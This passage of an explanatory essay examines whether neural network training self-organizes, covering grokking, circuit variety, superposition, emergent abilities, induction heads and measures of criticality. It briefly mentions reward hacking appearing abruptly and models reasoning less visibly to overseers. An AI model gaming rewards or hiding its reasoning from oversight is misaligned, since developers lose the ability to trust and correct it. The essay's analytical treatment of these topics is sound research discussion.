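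The circuit also formed gradually. The network had memorized its training examples after about 1,400 passes through them, but it did badly on new pairs until around pass 10,000, when its accuracy on them suddenly rose to nearly 100%. The trigonometric circuit had been growing since the end of memorization. Weight decay favoured it because it needs smaller weights than memorizing does, and accuracy jumped as weight decay removed the memorized solution. This delayed generalization is known as grokking, and researchers have since tried to measure avalanches in it like those in a sandpile.

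Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other seeds. Every network learned the same method, but with different frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

All five networks finished memorizing at about the same time, but the trigonometric circuit took a different length of time to form in each.

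All frequencies suit the task equally well. Since 113 is prime, multiplying every number by the same constant can turn any frequency into any other without changing which sums are correct. Only the random sample of training pairs could slightly favour some frequencies. The network's selection of frequencies is therefore a good example of symmetry breaking.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how a neuron acquires its frequency. They trained a simpler network, with 512 hidden neurons, on addition modulo 23, for which there are 11 possible frequencies. At the start, each neuron's random weights contain a little of all 11, which then grow at different rates. The frequency that starts out largest and whose incoming and outgoing waves are best aligned outgrows the others, and by the end of training it is the only one left in the neuron.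 For a simplified version of the network, they proved that this frequency's lead grows exponentially.

This is very close to Turing's mechanism, but the competition is among frequencies *within* a neuron. In the early stage that the proof covers, the neurons hardly affect one another. The 512 neurons cover all 11 frequencies, and those that share a frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel out. Hundreds of independent random choices might produce much the same pattern, so this apparent division of labour isn't proof that interactions among the neurons created it.

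### Different circuits for the same task

Changing the network's design can change the method as well as the frequencies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and varied the strength of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the input. With strong attention, the networks mostly used the method that Nanda and colleagues found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The Clock requires multiplying numbers that depend on the two inputs, which attention makes possible.

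With weak attention, another method was more common. The network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice of the disc contains it, so Zhong and colleagues call it the Pizza. The method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because the halfway point is then at the centre, where all the slices meet. Networks reduced these errors by using several circles. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer 33% of the time, and three circles 91%.

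The change from one method to the other was fairly sharp as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. This resembles a threshold in a physical system, with attention as the control parameter. All the networks in this comparison answered every test question correctly, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

Many networks used neither method in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in neat circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or in more complicated curves.

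*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that this variety is mostly superficial. In their account, each neuron responds to a set of answers spaced around the circle, and combining several such sets leaves only the right answer. Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention all do this. Neurons from all three kinds of network looked alike once McCracken and colleagues relabelled the numbers to give every neuron the same frequency. They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number in trained networks grew at that rate.

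These findings are compatible, since Zhong and colleagues compare the steps of a calculation and McCracken and colleagues compare its overall plan. As with Gershenson and Heylighen's four states, whether the networks count as having the same solution depends on how finely one describes them. A broad enough description will make almost any two solutions match, so a claim that networks converge on one algorithm should specify the level of detail. Someone who wants to find and edit a circuit usually needs the finer description.

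A mathematician could have predicted something like the trigonometric circuit from the task itself. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives a formula for weights that solve the problem in a simple network, using waves that reinforce one another at the right answer. Developers did not specify the circuit, but the training signal rewarded it.

### The geometry of superposition

The circle in modular addition is in some sense already in the task. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues found geometric order that was not in the data at all. They studied what happens when a network has to represent more features than it has room for. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Superposition means storing several features in the same neurons.

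Their toy network compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here *x* is the list of features, and the matrix *W* assigns each feature an arrow in the smaller space. *Wᵀ* uses the same arrows to read the features back out, *b* is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the reconstruction error.

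With five features and two dimensions, the network could represent two features with perpendicular arrows and leave out the other three. It does roughly this when features are often active together. When each feature is rarely active, all five can share the space, and their arrows tend to point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If one feature is active with a value of 1, its two nearest neighbours wrongly receive 0.31 and the two farther ones receive −0.81. ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative offset reduces the positive ones. The remaining errors are small compared with the benefit of storing three more features.

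In larger versions, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Overlapping arrows increase the loss, so training pushes them apart, rather like electric charges repelling one another on a sphere. In the basic experiment, the features were independent, equally common and equally important, so nothing in the data resembled a pentagon. The shape came from interactions between the arrows under a loss that rewarded accurate reconstruction. Of the cases here, this one is the most similar to Turing's peaks and the hardest to explain as the product of a template.

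The result may not apply widely. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls some of the structure "too elegant to be true" and suggests that it is partly peculiar to the toy network. A later review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that the shapes change with the training objective, and that features that often occur together can form clusters and loops instead. It also describes quantities in language models that follow curved surfaces, which don't fit the picture of one arrow per feature.

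Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for a well-known real case. Researchers had found neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. He reports that in a network with an improved design but the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis. If he is right, the pentagons are still an example of order that nobody specified, but they are weaker evidence about how large networks store information.

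### What the loss leaves open

The loss determines what each of these networks must compute, but there is often more than one way to compute it. The random seed determines which one the network learns. A deep linear network has to match the strength of each pattern, but it can divide that strength between its layers in any way. A network that adds modulo 113 needs several frequencies, but almost any will work. In the toy network, rotating the pentagon doesn't change the output, and five equivalent features can occupy its corners in 12 equally good orders.

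The random seed is only one of the factors that determine which solution a network learns when several would achieve a low loss. Weight decay favoured the trigonometric circuit over memorization, although both fitted the training examples, and the amount of attention influenced whether networks learned the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Developers control both factors, whether or not they know their effects. Networks can also be more alike than the range of possible weights would suggest. For example, large models trained on similar data often develop similar representations.

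Because of this variation, a researcher who finds the frequency-14 neurons in one network can't expect to find them in the next, even if the networks differ just in their random seed. Only the method for finding such neurons, and perhaps the general form of the circuit, carries over.

Nobody knows how much of a large language model's internal structure the loss determines, because nobody has a full description of that structure. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working toward one by breaking models into understandable components and tracing how these interact. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that the team had shifted its focus toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was concern that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out, which makes problems harder to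 catch by reading their output. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda co-wrote. Both teams still study the insides of models, but they now concentrate on particular problems, such as explaining why a model misbehaved.

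## Capabilities that appear without being planned

Researchers can test a language model's capabilities without knowing its circuits. If capabilities self-organize, some should appear at a threshold, and the random seed should affect the result.

### The claim of emergent abilities

A language model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation. Particular abilities can be much less regular. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gave a well-known example from GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2020:

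| Parameters | Correct three-digit additions |
|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | Less than 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

A model's loss is easier to predict than its skill at a specific task such as three-digit addition, because the loss averages over a vast range of text and three-digit addition is a tiny part of it. Researchers have compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any single day.

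Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They start from a general idea, adapted from Steinhardt, that quantitative changes in a system can produce qualitative changes in its behaviour. For language models, they use a narrower definition, calling an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Performance stays near chance up to some size and then climbs well above it, which they call a phase transition.

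The size at which an ability appears can vary between models. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. Failure at a large size can also be misleading. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later managed the task at 540 billion parameters without a major redesign.

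### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose that an answer counts as correct only if all of its *L* tokens are right, and that the model gets each token right with probability *p*. If errors are independent,

accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

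| Accuracy per token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds only 3 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so it will usually appear to lack the ability.

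The formula makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look much less dramatic. If every sum had three digits, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Accuracy per digit would rise no more with each doubling in size above 13 billion parameters than below. This calculation is rough because some sums have four digits and one missed carry can make several digits wrong.

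Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3 models by scoring the same answers in two ways. As the models grew, accuracy on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication rose abruptly, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model's top choice among several options is right. They also produced "emergent" abilities in small image networks by choosing a suitable scoring cutoff.

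Wei and colleagues had seen part of this problem. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a cutoff. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. When they rescored LaMDA's answers using the probabilities themselves, its jumps disappeared.

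Their measure for arithmetic is open to criticism. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that a model which adds 4237 and 5487 and gets 2724 has only one wrong token, though it is off by 7,000. A nearly correct sum is useless to someone who needs a correct one, and an attack on a computer system may likewise work only if every step does. The scoring argument therefore matters most for forecasting. Developers who track accuracy per token may be able to predict an ability, but it can still become usable within a fairly narrow range of model sizes.

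*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how averaging over a mixture of easy and hard questions can also produce an apparent threshold that disappears when the two groups are scored separately.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that some abilities may really appear abruptly, and several jumps remain under better measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on a similar exam in Chinese. Performance began to rise once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, whether measured by accuracy or by the probability of the right answer. But this threshold isn't universal. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in such abilities after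 a change in the kind of data.

Comparisons across many published models look smoother. In 2025, Sun and Wang analysed thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. But those models differ in design and training data, which would blur a sharp transition even if each model family had one.

### Induction heads

A jump is more interesting if something inside the network changes at the same time. The best-known case involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and looked for heads that continue repeated sequences (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). If "leys" followed "Durs" earlier in a text, such an *induction head* makes the model more likely to predict "leys" the next time "Durs" appears.

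In a standard transformer, an induction head works together with an attention head in an earlier layer. The earlier head attaches to each token information about the token before it. The induction head uses this information to find a token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and raises the probability of that token coming next. This works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred together in training.

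Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text, by how much lower its loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to roughly 0.4, where it stayed. Induction heads formed in the same window. Loss varies continuously, so a scoring cutoff can't explain the jump. The change also made some predictions worse. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, models predicted the first "Mrs Potter" less well than before.

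The heads and the ability appear at the same time, but this doesn't show that the heads cause the ability. For instance, the network might have become able to combine its layers at that point in training, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. Olsson and colleagues therefore tried two interventions.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" redesigned the attention heads so that each could directly mix in information about the previous token, which allowed a single layer to form an induction head. One-layer models, which normally develop very little in-context learning, now developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. The paper also tested trained models with individual heads removed. In small transformers made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads.

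This is good evidence of causation in small models. For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments and only about 15 snapshots of training, so the evidence is mostly correlational.

The two heads also interact much like the two layers of a deep linear network, since each is more useful once the other exists. This could make them grow abruptly, but the interventions tested whether the circuit matters, not why it formed so quickly.

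### Syntactic attention

Some attention heads in BERT, which picked up grammar by predicting missing words, specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained the model with three random seeds. During training, they measured how closely its attention matched the grammatical structure of sentences and how often it preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs where only one was grammatical.

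In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this fall, and the grammar scores began to rise abruptly soon afterwards. The jumps remained under continuous measures.

To test for cause, Chen and colleagues changed the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

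A positive λ penalizes the structure and a negative one rewards it. Models trained with the penalty throughout never showed the usual jump in grammar scores. Unlike removing a head from a finished model, this experiment bears on whether the network needed the structure to learn grammar. The evidence is imperfect because the penalty discourages the model from using the words that matter most for grammar, which could harm it in other ways. Differences in the structure between seeds also didn't predict differences in capability.

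Rewarding the structure sped up early learning but produced a worse final model. Penalizing it for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model, though this advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure competes with another useful strategy, which the network learns sooner when the structure is held back.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one training run at each size, so a jump could partly reflect luck. To test this, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the test numbers had 40.

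At many model sizes, most runs either handled the longer numbers well or mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. If a fifth of runs succeed at one size and four fifths at the next, a researcher who trains one model at each size will probably see the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, and infer a threshold between the two sizes.

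There was also a real threshold at a smaller size. No one-layer model succeeded, and successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers. Most three-layer runs still failed, so an ability can become possible at a much smaller size than the one at which it becomes usual. The split between the groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

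Training a large model hundreds of times is too expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers made 80 copies of Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, and randomized the last attention layer and the output layer in each. They then trained each copy further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the version with 0.5 billion parameters, nearly all copies failed when 5% of the data was MMLU. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all of them performed at or above roughly the level of chance. The version with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached that level at 10%. The failures were mostly failures to answer in multiple-choice format, so the results are better evidence about learning a format than about knowledge.

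Their third experiment concerned a rule of English. To turn "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move" into a question, a speaker moves the main auxiliary verb, "does", to the front. A model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary, "doesn't", which gives nonsense here but works for simpler sentences. Every question in the training data fitted both rules, while the other sentences favoured one rule or the other to varying degrees. When 90% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, most six-layer models applied it every time, but some applied the wrong rule every time. Smaller, three-layer models didn't split and scored around 70%.

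These runs differed more than the self-organization analogy predicted. Turing's two specimens had almost the same pattern after renumbering, and all runs of the modular addition network learned the same task, but here the runs learned different rules that were equivalent only on the training questions. So if a safety test finds no dangerous ability in one model, that is weak evidence about another model of the same size trained with a different seed.

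Training runs can turn out differently even when their starting weights are almost identical. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites a 2021 experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as randomizing all the starting weights again.

Chance also affects when an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models with snapshots saved throughout training. They compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On the simple task of repeating a sequence of digits, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten did at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds. Within a run, the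 probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one snapshot and the next.

The jump coincided with a change in attention. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first snapshot that could do a task and inserted them into the snapshot before it. The earlier model then did the task almost as well as the later one. This is evidence that the patterns helped cause the jump, but the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which made a positive result more likely. The tasks were also simple, and models with billions of parameters may behave differently.

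Some structures form at more consistent times. Induction heads formed in about the same window of training in many models, and BERT's syntactic attention appeared at about the same step in all three runs. This may be because these structures reduce the loss on a large share of all text, so training pushes strongly and consistently toward them. The push toward a narrow skill would be weaker, leaving its timing more to chance.

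### Percolation and limited capacity

The formula for ten correct tokens has no real threshold, because accuracy rises continuously from the start. Percolation theory describes how a real one can form. It studies what happens to a network of points as someone adds links at random. In a very large network, the share *S* of points in the biggest connected group satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

where *c* is the average number of links per point:

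| Average links per point | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the biggest group | 0% | 0% | 18% | 31% | 58% | 80% |

When points have fewer than one link each on average (*c* < 1), the network contains only small, separate groups. As *c* rises above 1, a single group rapidly grows to include most of the network, though each added link is no different from the ones before. The share of points in this group grows continuously from zero, so *c* = 1 is a critical point in the same sense as *r* = 0 in Turing's equation.

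*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies this idea to transformers trained on a formal language, which is an artificial language with exact rules. If the points are concepts and the links are combinations that a model has learned, the model might be able to relate two concepts it has never seen together only when a chain of links connects them. Such chains would be common only above the threshold. The structure of the data would determine where the threshold lies, so researchers could test the idea by changing that structure and checking whether the jump moves as predicted. There would be no reason to expect that particular shift if the improvement were smooth and only looked abrupt because of scoring.

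Thresholds can also come from limited capacity. Berti and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 in which Gu and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a certain share of biographies, a model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Making the model larger also produced an abrupt change in memorization, and both thresholds appeared in the loss as well as in accuracy. Gu and colleagues explain this by assuming that a well-trained model divides its limited capacity so as to minimize the loss. The biographies then get almost no capacity until storing them lowers the loss more than the next-best use of that capacity. The threshold is real, but this explanation relies on minimizing the loss and does not require local interactions between parts of the network.

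### Forecasting and reinforcement learning

If jumps in ability follow from smoother underlying changes, they should be predictable. Berti and colleagues list several forecasting methods, including predicting a model's loss and then its performance from that loss, using easier tasks as a guide, and measuring very low success rates more precisely. Another method is to fine-tune smaller models. Zhao and colleagues cite Snell and colleagues (2024), who found that some abilities appear in smaller models after training on the task itself. The scale at which these abilities appear without such training may therefore partly reflect how rare the task was in the pretraining data.

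Seed dependence limits all of these methods. Even when a forecast of the average across runs is right, the next model can differ greatly from it, so a useful forecast would give both the probability that a run gains the ability and how well the model would perform if it did.

There is less evidence about abilities gained in reinforcement learning. Berti and colleagues report a shift during such training, in which models first improve at carrying out steps and later at planning a strategy. This shift could look abrupt because, unlike in pretraining, the training signal itself includes all-or-nothing scoring when an automatic check rewards only a correct final result. A model that completes each of ten steps with probability 0.5 receives a reward about once in 1,000 attempts, which gives it very little to learn from. At 0.8 per step, it receives one about every nine attempts. Progress therefore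 brings more rewards and further progress, though this positive feedback depends on a score for the whole attempt.

Unwanted behaviour can accelerate in the same way. Olsson and colleagues say that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, can appear abruptly.

### What an abrupt gain shows

A task can have its own cutoff, even when a continuous measure rules out one in the test. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on a puzzle with 16 input bits. Each output depended on whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones. A network that has found only two of those bits can still do no better than guess, however fine the scoring is.

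The loss on this puzzle stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops. In the drop that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, two attention heads together found the three bits for one output. Networks trained from different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. When the researchers biased the attention toward the right bits, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned the whole puzzle smoothly and almost at once.

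This simple puzzle therefore produces abrupt gains, dependence on the seed and an internal change that coincides with each gain. Self-organization would produce all three, but so would any search for a solution that works only when all its parts are in place. For example, someone trying combinations on a lock also succeeds suddenly and at an unpredictable time, without any self-organization.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. Induction heads and syntactic attention are among the better candidates, and the causal evidence for them is fairly good in small models. Krakauer and colleagues likewise want evidence of an internal mechanism before calling an ability emergent. But strong evidence that a mechanism exists doesn't explain how it formed. To attribute it to self-organization, researchers would need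 to show that growth in one part of the network speeds up growth in others, or that a network close to the jump recovers unusually slowly from small disturbances.

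## Attempts to measure self-organization in trained networks

Some researchers have tried to measure self-organization directly in trained networks with tools from physics and neuroscience. They have examined the weights of language models, the activity of a network that recognizes digits, and the gradients of small networks around the moment they learn. All of these measurements change a great deal during training, but almost anything one can measure in a network changes during training, so it matters what result would have counted against self-organization.

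### Fractal patterns in the weights

Xiao, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models*, studied the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They treat a model as a map on which strongly connected neurons are close together. For two directly connected neurons,

distance = 1/|weight| + 1

so a weight of 0.05 gives a distance of 21, and a weight of 0.01 gives 101. Longer paths carry a steep extra penalty. Xiao and colleagues sampled 64 neurons from each layer, rounded the distances to whole numbers, and averaged the results over ten samples.

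Xiao and colleagues then counted how many neurons lie within a distance *r* of a given neuron. This count grows as *r*² if points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, and as *r* if they are spread evenly along a line. In a fractal, a pattern that looks similar at different scales, the exponent need not be a whole number, and a *multifractal* has different exponents in different places. To find the range of exponents, they took the share of each neuron's neighbours that lie within *r*, raised it to a power *q*, and added up the results for all neurons. Changing *q* changes which neurons dominate the sum. Measuring how fast the sum grows with *r* at each *q* gives a spectrum of exponents.

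Two numbers summarize this spectrum. The most common exponent, α₀, serves as a measure of irregularity, and the width of the spectrum, *w*, as a measure of variety. Xiao and colleagues combine them into a "degree of emergence" at training step *t*:

E = (w(t)/w(0)) × log(α₀(0)/α₀(t))

If the width grows by half and α₀ falls from 3.0 to 2.4, *E* is 1.5 × ln 1.25, or about 0.33. If α₀ stays the same, *E* is zero however much the width grows, and if α₀ rises, *E* is negative.

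In the models with more than 100 million parameters, α₀ fell until about step 35,000 and then levelled off. The model with 1 billion parameters gave these results:

| Training step | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 13,000 | 53,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a word from a long passage) | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
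| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

*E* rises along with LAMBADA and PIQA, and Xiao and colleagues take this as support for their measure. It is weak support, because any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate. Over the ten checkpoints they list for this model, the correlation between *E* and PIQA is 0.98. The formula *t*/(*t* + 5,000) contains no information about the network except how long it has trained, and its correlation with PIQA is 0.995. (The 5,000 is hand-picked, but picking it takes no great skill.)

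The details fit less well. SciQ scores had already doubled by step 1,000, when *E* was still zero. At step 53,000, the 1-billion model had a higher *E* than the 1.4-billion model (0.72 against 0.65), although the larger model scored higher on PIQA and SciQ. The LAMBADA scores listed for these two models are identical at all ten checkpoints, which looks like a copying error.

WSC scores had already fallen by step 1,000, when *E* was still zero, and they stayed flat while *E* rose. Scores on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, fluctuated around chance. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these two tests are of limited use for assessing models. They may be right about WSC. Since 0.63 and 0.37 add up to 1, the model may have switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. But if benchmarks count as support for *E* when they agree with it and are dismissed as bad tests when they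 don't, no benchmark could count against it. Choosing the benchmarks beforehand would avoid this problem.

The two smallest models could have been a harder test. In the 14-million-parameter model, α₀ rose slightly, and in the 31-million-parameter model it barely fell after step 5,000. Xiao and colleagues interpreted this as an absence of self-organization and did not calculate *E* for either model. Small models also learn to predict text, though less well, so it would be useful to know whether these models' scores improved while *E* stayed flat or went negative. The image network ResNet-18 raises a similar problem because it showed no clear multifractal structure, though networks of this kind are good at recognizing images.

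Weight growth alone might change *E*. If every weight doubled, most of the effect would cancel, because the analysis compares each distance with the largest one. The added 1 and the rounding don't cancel, but they matter little for small weights. Uneven growth is a bigger problem, because a few large weights among many small ones spread out the distances, whatever the weights are connected to.

*E* does not capture most of what makes a network work. It ignores the sign of every weight, so flipping half the signs at random would ruin the model but leave *E* unchanged. When Xiao and colleagues calculate how much computation their method needs, they compare each neuron only with neurons in the next layer. In that version, randomly reassigning each neuron's outgoing weights to different targets would also leave *E* about the same.

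Xiao and colleagues' best evidence comes from fine-tuning BERT on data that was 80% random noise. *E* fell along with the model's scores on reading comprehension and inference, so it doesn't simply rise with the number of training steps. But training on noise also changes the sizes of the weights, so the result still doesn't separate the effect of size from that of organization. They acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between *E* and performance.

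### Correlations among neurons

Chuanbo Liu and Jin Wang argue in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* that training is better understood as "an evolutionary process within a self-organizing system" than as a search for the lowest loss.

Liu and Wang trained three-layer networks, with between 30 and 1,010 neurons, to recognize handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. At many points in training they measured how strongly the activities of each pair of neurons correlated across images. They then drew a graph linking any two neurons whose correlation exceeded a threshold, usually 0.5. Correlations grew within about ten training steps, peaked at step 37, and settled into a slower decline by about step 100, which they mark as the transition. Over the remaining 200,000 steps the graph became smaller and more compact. The loss fell quickly and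 smoothly before the transition and slowly and noisily after it.

Liu and Wang call this a second-order phase transition, meaning that the network passes continuously through a critical point, as in percolation. Part of their evidence is that the largest connected group grows in proportion to the number of neurons. In percolation, however, the largest group at the critical point contains only a tiny fraction of a very large network. A group that contains a fixed share of the neurons suggests that the network is already past the critical point.

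Thresholds in physics get sharper as a system grows, and the percolation curve has a true corner only in an infinitely large network. But Liu and Wang found that the transition faded in their larger models, which kept large correlated groups to the end of training. They attribute the transition to "cross-talk" among a limited number of neurons. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the transition a feature of small networks, and even their largest network is tiny compared with a language model.

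They also found that the number of links per neuron in the trained networks followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.34, and that the size of cliques (groups of neurons that are all linked to each other) followed one with an exponent of about 3.02. Neither quantity can vary over a very wide range in networks this small.

A third power law concerns the size of the smallest subnetwork that can still recognize a given digit. These subnetworks have only tens of connections, compared with around ten thousand in the full network, and Liu and Wang report that they did even better than the full network on new images. The sizes of the subnetworks followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.5, the same as for neuronal avalanches, which are bursts of activity that spread from cell to cell in brains. But Liu and Wang got this distribution by pooling all ten digits and every training setup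 they tried. Since larger networks had larger subnetworks, the exponent depends partly on which network sizes they chose to train. The subnetworks also differ from avalanches because they are fixed sets of connections rather than activity that spreads over time.

In Liu and Wang's controls, randomized weights didn't follow the power law that the trained weights did, and runs that failed to converge lacked heavy tails (an unusually large number of extreme values). The heavy tails therefore accompany successful learning, but they could still be a product of reducing the loss, which the failed runs did badly. Liu and Wang also simulated a rule that strengthens connections between strongly correlated neurons and moves other connection strength around at random, and got a similar distribution of weights. Such a rule could produce the distribution, but their networks didn't use it, and Liu and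 Wang concede that training follows "a global update strategy" instead.

### Avalanches in the gradients

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Ping Wang, 2026) looks for avalanches in the gradients, the slopes that backpropagation computes for the weights. Ping Wang is not the Jin Wang of the digit study.

The method borrows from models of earthquakes. It places every weight on an artificial random graph, where each has about four neighbours. This graph has nothing to do with how the neural network is wired. Any weight whose gradient is among the largest tenth "topples": it keeps 70% of its gradient and shares the other 30% equally among its neighbours. That can push a neighbour over the threshold, and the process repeats for up to 20 rounds. The size of the avalanche is the total number of topplings. Wang repeats this for networks with different numbers of weights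 *N* and fits

largest avalanche ∝ N^D

where *D* is what Wang calls the effective dimension.

The main experiment used networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 weights, with six seeds for each size. They learned XOR, a function of two bits that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. *D* was about 0.90 before the networks suddenly learned the task and about 1.20 afterwards. The largest avalanche in the largest network was therefore about 18 times the size of that in the smallest network before learning, and about 47 times after it. Random gradients gave a *D* of 0.99 for all five kinds of graph Wang used.

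The estimates of *D* rest on the six seeds per size. The paper also mentions 1,000 seeds, but these test a different result, that the weights briefly became about 25% more unequal in size around the moment of learning. This inequality peaked no more than ten passes through the data before or after the learning.

XOR has only four possible inputs, and the networks trained and were tested on all of them. They therefore couldn't show grokking in the usual sense, which requires new examples to test on. A second paper, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), fills this gap with transformers that learned addition modulo 59. This time *D* went the other way:

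| Task | *D* before | *D* after |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Addition modulo 59 | 1.12 | 0.92 |

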